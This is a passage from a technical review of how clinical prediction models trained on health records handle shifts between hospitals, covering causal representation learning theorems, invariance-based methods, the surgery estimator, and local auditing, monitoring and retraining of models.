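where n is the number of hidden variables and s is the number that have no effects on the others. Joining every pair of variables that are directly related, or that share an effect, gives a network with m links and t triangles. Ten variables in a simple causal chain require 56 environments, and ten that all influence one another require 284, more than the 208 hospitals in eICU.

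Other theorems need fewer environments. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of environments needed can grow only logarithmically with the number of hidden variables, and bound the errors from a limited number of samples. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments are enough to learn the causal graph of an invertible model if they differ enough. So the number of hospitals is probably not the main obstacle.

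### Do health records meet the conditions?

The condition on g, the function that turns physiology into a record, is harder to meet. Ng and colleagues require g to be smooth, the same in every environment, and invertible, so that the record determines the hidden variables exactly. If nobody orders a lactate test, a patient with a level of 1 and a patient with a level of 4 can both be recorded as −1, so the record no longer determines the level. Diagnosis codes are worse, because a column of zeros and ones cannot hold a continuous measure of severity. The theorem therefore does not apply when records lose information in this way, which is what makes the sepsis example ambiguous.

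Hospitals and insurers also code the same patient differently, so g changes between environments. A researcher could add coding habits to the hidden variables, which would make g the same everywhere, but g would still not be invertible. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* concludes that changes between environments can identify a representation only if the model limits which mechanisms and which parts of the measurement process may change. In health records, almost any mechanism or part of the measurement process may change.

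Lee and colleagues assume that the record is a noiseless weighted sum of the hidden variables, and that some environments intervene on some of these variables, cutting them off from their usual causes. For every pair of variables, one environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Five well-chosen environments, plus one without interventions, can meet this condition for ten variables. Lee and colleagues have in mind experiments that switch off several genes at a time. Hospitals differ in their patients and treatments, but none of them cuts blood pressure off from its usual causes.

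Some proposals for clinical data assume the disputed point. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) outlines an identification argument in which disease prevalence and the relation between disease and outcome are the same in every environment. The two hospitals in the sepsis example would then have had the same case mix and care, so there would have been no gap to explain.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try something more ambitious, which is to learn from the data which kind of invariance to enforce. Their method chooses between three causal structures by checking which invariance a predictive model can satisfy. It chose the right structure in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published causal networks. But they assume that the environment does not directly alter the relation between features and outcome, an assumption that fails when a hospital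 has its own sepsis protocol. They motivate the method with a hospital example but did not test it on patient records. On the coloured digits, it classified 45% of the test images correctly, compared with 27% for ordinary training, but both are below the 50% expected from guessing. In one set of photographs and drawings, none of the three invariances held exactly, so the method could only choose the closest.

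Their earlier method, in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025), assumes that the outcome causes the features, as when a tumour changes the look of a tissue sample. It classified 84% of tumour images from several hospitals correctly, compared with 66% for the best competitor. Three of the ten competitors scored around 40% on this yes-or-no task, which suggests poor tuning. Every patient in such a dataset has a tissue image, so the test doesn't show whether the method can handle selective measurement.

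Data from different environments are not always necessary. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) prove that, apart from exceptional cases, a single dataset can reveal hidden yes-or-no variables and the causal relations between them. They give diseases that produce symptoms as a motivating example, but tested the method on educational assessments and synthetic images. Each recorded item must depend on only a few hidden variables, and the items must be independent of one another once those variables are known. Health records can violate the second condition because one entry often triggers the next. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a culture, a lactate test and antibiotics together, and a coder later reads about all of them in the notes. The method could treat the suspicion as another hidden variable, but the variables it found would be unlabeled, so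 the results would not show which was the suspicion and which was the infection.

### A theorem built for differently enrolled patients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed *DISCERN*, the method that most closely matches clinical data, for groups of patients enrolled in different ways. For example, a memory clinic's Alzheimer's patients may be older than its healthy volunteers. Age and any brain measurement that changes with age then predict the diagnosis partly because of who enrolled.

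DISCERN finds the directions in which patients with the same disease state differ between cohorts. It summarizes a patient's position along these directions in a statistic U and subtracts the evidence that U carries:

evidence = log [p(z | disease) / p(z | no disease)] − log [p(U | disease) / p(U | no disease)].

The resulting quantity takes the patient's age into account when interpreting a brain scan, without counting age itself as evidence of disease. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can be identified from at least three suitably different cohorts, even without labels for the patients' true disease states. They assume that the cohorts enrol different mixes of patients but measure them in the same way. They also assume that the hidden variables are available in coordinates where each disease state has a normal distribution, with the same spread and correlations in every cohort.

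They tested each part of this argument on simulated patients, with the link between background and disease reversed in the test cohort. When they gave the method the true hidden variables, which a hospital does not have, the correction raised the AUROC for the disease state from 0.04 to 0.88 in one type of simulation and from 0.27 to 0.83 in another. When the method had to learn the variables from the data, the AUROC was only 0.12 and 0.31, well below chance. A classifier trained on labelled samples could still extract the information from the learned representation, but it was not in the form that the theorem requires.

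The correction also lowered performance when the test cohort had the same link as the training data, but stronger. DISCERN reached 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.98 or more for the uncorrected model.

Zhu and colleagues also used DISCERN to predict deaths in intensive care, training on eICU and testing on MIMIC-IV, then the reverse. It reached AUROCs of 0.818 and 0.812, compared with 0.782 and 0.777 for the same network trained ordinarily. Most of the gain came from the correction, so it may well be useful. But DISCERN's lead over other networks trained ordinarily, which reached 0.808 and 0.792, was only 0.01 to 0.02. The two databases also differ in how staff measure and chart, which violates the theorem's assumption. Zhu and colleagues say that the results do not verify that the method recovered a disease state.

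### Checks against known causes

Nobody knows the true hidden variables in a health record, so researchers have to check these methods on systems whose hidden variables they know. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used an optical experiment whose inputs they controlled. They chose methods representing different approaches, and none consistently recovered the inputs. Most failed even on simpler, simulated measurements, so violated assumptions cannot be the only problem.

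*CausalVerse* (2025) tested such methods on simulated scenes that did not always satisfy their assumptions. For one method, the representation as a whole predicted the hidden variables almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But its average score for matching individual variables one to one was 0.43. A low score was expected, because the method was designed to recover blocks of variables. For a health record, though, such a result would mean that the representation could contain both physiology and care process but still mix them together, as it does after ordinary training.

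Recovering the right variables would still not be enough for choosing treatments. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where the hidden variables are identifiable but the causal model built on them wrongly predicts the effects of actions. Ruling this out requires further assumptions about what each action changes. A sepsis model might correctly isolate blood pressure as a variable but mispredict the effects of a drug that raises it, because the drug also acts on the heart.

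## What can knowledge and experiments from outside the records add?

In the example of the two sepsis hospitals, the death counts could not show which hospital gave better care, but the flag's error rate, a fact from outside the records, would have. Outside information can also come from experts who know how the records are created, from changes in care unrelated to the individual patient, and from checks on a model after training.

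### Marking the mechanisms that will change

Clinicians and coders often know which entries depend on local policy, even when the data can't show it. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, ask them to draw a causal graph and mark every variable whose mechanism they expect to differ between hospitals. The developer can then drop the features that depend on a marked mechanism, or adjust for it.

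Their example uses aspirin and lung cancer, but a procedure code works equally well. Suppose a model detects deep infections after abdominal surgery from two inputs, the code for an epidural (pain relief through a thin tube near the spine) and severe pain on the third day. Infection causes pain, which an epidural dulls. Frailty, which nobody records, raises the risk of infection and affects who gets an epidural. The experts mark the epidural because each hospital has its own policy on epidurals.

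In this invented case, half the patients are frail. Infections occur in 30% of frail patients and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. The training hospital gives epidurals to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others, while a new hospital does the reverse. Among infected patients, 80% have severe pain without an epidural and 60% with one. Among uninfected patients, the figures are 20% and 10%.

At the training hospital, 26% of patients with an epidural have an infection, compared with 14% of those without, and the new hospital has the opposite pattern. Dropping the epidural code does not fully solve the problem, because pain also depends on who got an epidural. Among patients in severe pain, 52% are infected at the training hospital and 56% at the new one. Dropping both the code and the pain input leaves a prediction of 20% for everyone.

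The researchers' "surgery estimator" instead calculates the risk as if the epidural had been assigned without regard to frailty:

P(infection | pain, do(epidural)) ∝ P(infection) × P(pain | infection, epidural).

For a patient with an epidural and severe pain, this gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for infection and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no infection, so the risk of infection is 0.12/0.20 = 60%.

| Patient | Ordinary model from the training hospital | Surgery estimator | True risk at the new hospital |
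|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural, severe pain | 68% | 60% | 49% |
| Epidural, no severe pain | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| No epidural, severe pain | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| No epidural, no severe pain | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The estimator still uses the fact that pain despite an epidural is more alarming, but not the information the code carries about frailty. Its predictions do not depend on the epidural policy, and at the new hospital they are closer to the truth than the ordinary model's in every row. At the training hospital, it is less accurate than the ordinary model, whose predictions there are exactly right.

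The guarantee depends on the graph. If frail patients also report less pain, the graph is missing an arrow, and the second factor in the formula changes with the policy. If infection rates differ between hospitals, the experts must mark infection too, and the estimator can then use only the second factor. It would give the first patient a score of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%, which may help rank patients but is not a realistic estimate of risk. For some graphs, no stable estimate of this kind exists.

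For a continuous measurement, *Counterfactual Normalization* proposes subtracting the effect of treatment. If beta blockers lower a patient's blood pressure by 15 points, the model receives the measured pressure plus 15. This requires a known causal graph, and the drug's effect must simply add to the effects of the patient's illnesses.

As with anchor regression, stability usually reduces accuracy somewhat when environments differ only a little. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) prove in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* that, for linear systems with normally distributed variables, a stable model has the same error in every environment. Their test on real data used bike rentals, not patients. In seasons absent from training, the stable model had a higher mean squared error (58 against 51), but its error varied much less.

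Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, found a similar trade-off in a simulation of lung cancer. Smoking and diet were the causal features, and lung volume was a misleading extra one. Including lung volume improved predictions in data like the training data but worsened them in a simulated randomized trial. Having the right features was not always enough, because when two features were strongly correlated and only one mattered, random forests, which average many decision trees, attributed part of its effect to the other.

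### A test in three hospitals

In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) applied this approach to 24,787 intensive care patients from three hospitals. An algorithm learned a partial causal graph from the records, so no expert had to draw one. The researchers then chose which shifts the model should be robust to. They reasoned that admission type and the time of day of laboratory tests reflect administrative habits, which should not affect a patient's predicted risk. They let predictions vary with differences in physiology, such as bicarbonate levels, because these could reflect real differences in treatment.

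The table gives median AUROCs for predicting death, with all models trained at hospital 1.

| Model | Features | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protection against every possible shift in the graph | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protection against the two chosen shifts | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The model that protected against everything performed worst at all three hospitals, which is a good argument for using clinical judgement. The evidence that the selective model transfers better is weaker. It gained only 0.01 to 0.02 at the other hospitals and lost 0.05 at the training hospital, even though the researchers had simulated the test times so that their link with death reversed between hospitals 1 and 3. The graph also came from the pooled records of all three hospitals, so the test hospitals were not entirely new.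 None of the three models simply left out admission type and test time, which would have been a useful comparison.

### When to predict, and what

Developers can reduce the influence of the care process without a graph by choosing when to make predictions. To detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, they could score every patient at the same hours after arrival and stop scoring a patient once someone orders a culture, antibiotics or a lactate test. Applying this cut-off only to patients who develop sepsis would bring back label leakage.

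Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, made predictions at fixed times in a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, every 24 hours starting 24 hours after admission. Fixed times are a sensible safeguard, but doctors have already acted on many of their suspicions by the end of the first day. The researchers also filled gaps in the data with earlier values or, where none existed, with later ones. Using later values can put information from after the prediction time into the model's inputs.

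Strict timing can change the conclusion of a model's evaluation, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model. That result does not show that training with strict timing produces a model that transfers better. Showing that would require a direct comparison of models trained with and without strict timing.

Early deaths need to be handled separately because they cut the record short. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 patients die within six hours of arrival, 30 of them before anyone can take blood. Of the 960 still alive at six hours, 400 have a blood test and 60 of these later die (15%), while 28 of the 560 without a test die (5%). If the developer pools all the deaths, mortality among untested patients nearly doubles to 9.8% (58 of 590), because some patients died too soon to be tested. Starting the prediction at six hours, among patients still alive, avoids this distortion, but a separate model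 would have to cover the first six hours, when the sickest patients most need help.

Death is the obvious outcome to use to keep coding differences out of the labels, but the Toronto study counted only deaths in hospital. A hospital that moved dying patients to hospices sooner would therefore appear safer. Kidney injury can be defined by a rise in creatinine, but only for patients whose creatinine was measured.

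Diagnosis codes can also cause problems as inputs. When Subasri and colleagues added groups of ICD-10 codes to their model, overall performance improved, but the gaps between disease groups widened. This influenced their choice of features.

### Changes that do not depend on the patient

Deliberately changing the care process provides the strongest outside information. In a randomized protocol, chance determines which patients or wards get a test. In a stepped-wedge roll-out, wards switch to a new routine in random order until all of them have it. Comparing wards that have and haven't switched in the same month separates the effect of the routine from other changes over time.

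A randomized protocol could answer the question about lactate that the invented hospital's records left open, and that even millions of ordinary records could not answer. Suppose the hospital tests a random 200 of the 800 patients it had left untested. If lactate is uninformative, about 20 of them will have high levels, and 1 of those will die. If it is very informative, about 12 will have high levels, and 10 of those will die.

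The laboratory would have to withhold these results from the doctors, because treatment based on them could change who dies, but withholding a dangerous result is hard to justify. If the doctors see the results, the experiment measures the combined effect of testing and treatment. That is useful for choosing a policy but does not isolate what lactate indicates about the patient.

A hospital could randomly divide its charts between two coding teams. Any systematic difference in diagnosis codes would then come from the coding, because the patients in the two groups would be alike apart from chance. Payment reforms are a weaker substitute because, although they change coding on a known date, they may also change treatment or who enrols with an insurer.

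Changes in test ordering at one Toronto hospital come close to a natural experiment. Use of BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, fell in 2015, and use of D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood clots, fell in 2018. Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in the data each time, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It also fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases after the BNP change and by 0.16 for digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. An upgrade of the troponin test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift.

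These drops in performance are consistent with a model that relies on test-ordering habits, but nobody randomized the changes, and the share of patients who died sometimes changed at the same time. It is also hard to see why fewer heart failure tests would hurt predictions most for nervous system diseases. Small subgroups or other changes at the hospital could explain part of the result.

The pandemic is even harder to interpret because patients' diseases changed along with the codes. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on earlier ICD-10 codes performed worse when new codes were introduced.

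### Testing a model that already exists

A hospital that has bought a model usually can't retrain it. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test that needs only the model's predictions and patient data from several environments. It works as follows for a feature j, with one hospital as the reference:

1. At every other hospital e, replace each patient's value of j with a random value from the reference hospital, and leave the other features unchanged.
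2. Calculate the average absolute change in the prediction, Cⱼ(e).
3. Compare these averages across the hospitals:

NSRⱼ = variance of Cⱼ(e) / (mean of Cⱼ(e))².

If the replacement changes the predicted risk by an average of 2 points at each of the other two hospitals, the normalised sensitivity ratio (NSR) is 0, which suggests a causal feature. If the average change is 1 point at one hospital and 3 at the other, the mean is 2, the variance is 1 and the ratio is 0.25, which suggests a spurious feature.

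The researchers prove that the test separates the two types perfectly in a linear system if three conditions hold. Most importantly, the causal features must have the same distribution in every environment. There must also be at least three environments, and the spurious features' averages must differ from the reference by unequal amounts. If the shifts are of the same size, such as +1 and −1, the ratio is zero for every feature. Small shifts are hard to detect because halving an already small shift divides the ratio by about 16.

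Hospitals rarely meet that last condition. Suppose average severity of illness is 1 standard deviation above the reference at one hospital and 3 above at another. In a linear model, replacing the severity values changes the prediction by 1.4 times the effect of one standard deviation at the first hospital and 3.0 times at the second, which gives a ratio of about 0.13. A billing code with the same shifts would get the same ratio. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that differences in case mix can make causal features look spurious.

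The formula also leaves out the patients' outcomes. In a linear model the feature's weight cancels out too, so the ratio depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between hospitals. It would be the same whether the model barely uses the feature or depends on it. It would also fail to flag a code that is equally common everywhere but predicts death at one hospital and survival at another.

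The test separated the features perfectly in simulations with at least five environments and large enough shifts. On bike rental data, its AUROC for separating causal from other features ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, depending on the version, and on wine data from 0.44 to 0.63. Temperature counted as a cause of bike rentals, although its average shifted by 6 to 9 °C between environments, which violates the stability condition. The researchers motivate the test with hospital readmissions, but results on these two real datasets provide little evidence of how it would perform on health records.

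*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a different audit, which tests how a fixed sepsis model would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test differently for the same kinds of patients. The method searches for the part of the test data, for example 40% of it, where the model performs worst. This part must have the same mix of demographics and disease as the whole, so only the ordering pattern can differ.

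The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to a hospital where 11% of patients had the test. A second hospital with similar patients tested 23%, and the model's accuracy there was close to the estimated worst case for that rate. Accuracy fell only slightly when the rate doubled. It fell further in samples where testing was less strongly associated with sepsis, so the researchers conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A version trained with the surgery estimator was more stable, but its advantage was statistically significant only in the worst 10% or less of the data.

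This is encouraging evidence from real patients, although high accuracy is easy to reach here. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be right 97.9% of the time. The audit also covers only situations present in the data. Emergency department records, for instance, can't show how a model would behave in intensive care.

### Checking and updating at each hospital

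Hospitals can also accept that associations will change, and validate, monitor and retrain the model locally. In Toronto, training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model pretrained on community hospitals alone. Adding more data from community hospitals made predictions worse at academic ones.

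Monitoring for lost accuracy is slow because the hospital must wait for outcomes. Subasri and colleagues therefore compared the model's recent predictions with its predictions for earlier patients, which requires no outcomes. Such a detector can respond to new coding, a new case mix or a new laboratory routine, but it can't tell them apart. It can also miss important changes, such as a new treatment that halves mortality at every level of predicted risk. The inputs and predictions could stay the same while every prediction became twice the true risk.

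When the detector found a shift, the researchers updated the model with recent data. During the pandemic, the updated model performed better than the unchanged one (p = 0.007), but the size of the benefit is unclear because the reported AUROC gain of 0.44 is probably a misprint. A gain that large is possible only if the unchanged model scored 0.56 or less. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data and allowed an update every 120 days. The researchers warn that other hospitals would need to find their own settings, and that updating can cause overfitting, feedback loops and the loss of earlier learning.

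*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* calls for a way to suspend a model when its performance deteriorates. This is sensible, but neither monitoring nor retraining will catch a model that is accurate for the wrong reason. The pneumonia model, for example, would stay accurate as long as the hospital kept sending asthmatics straight to intensive care.
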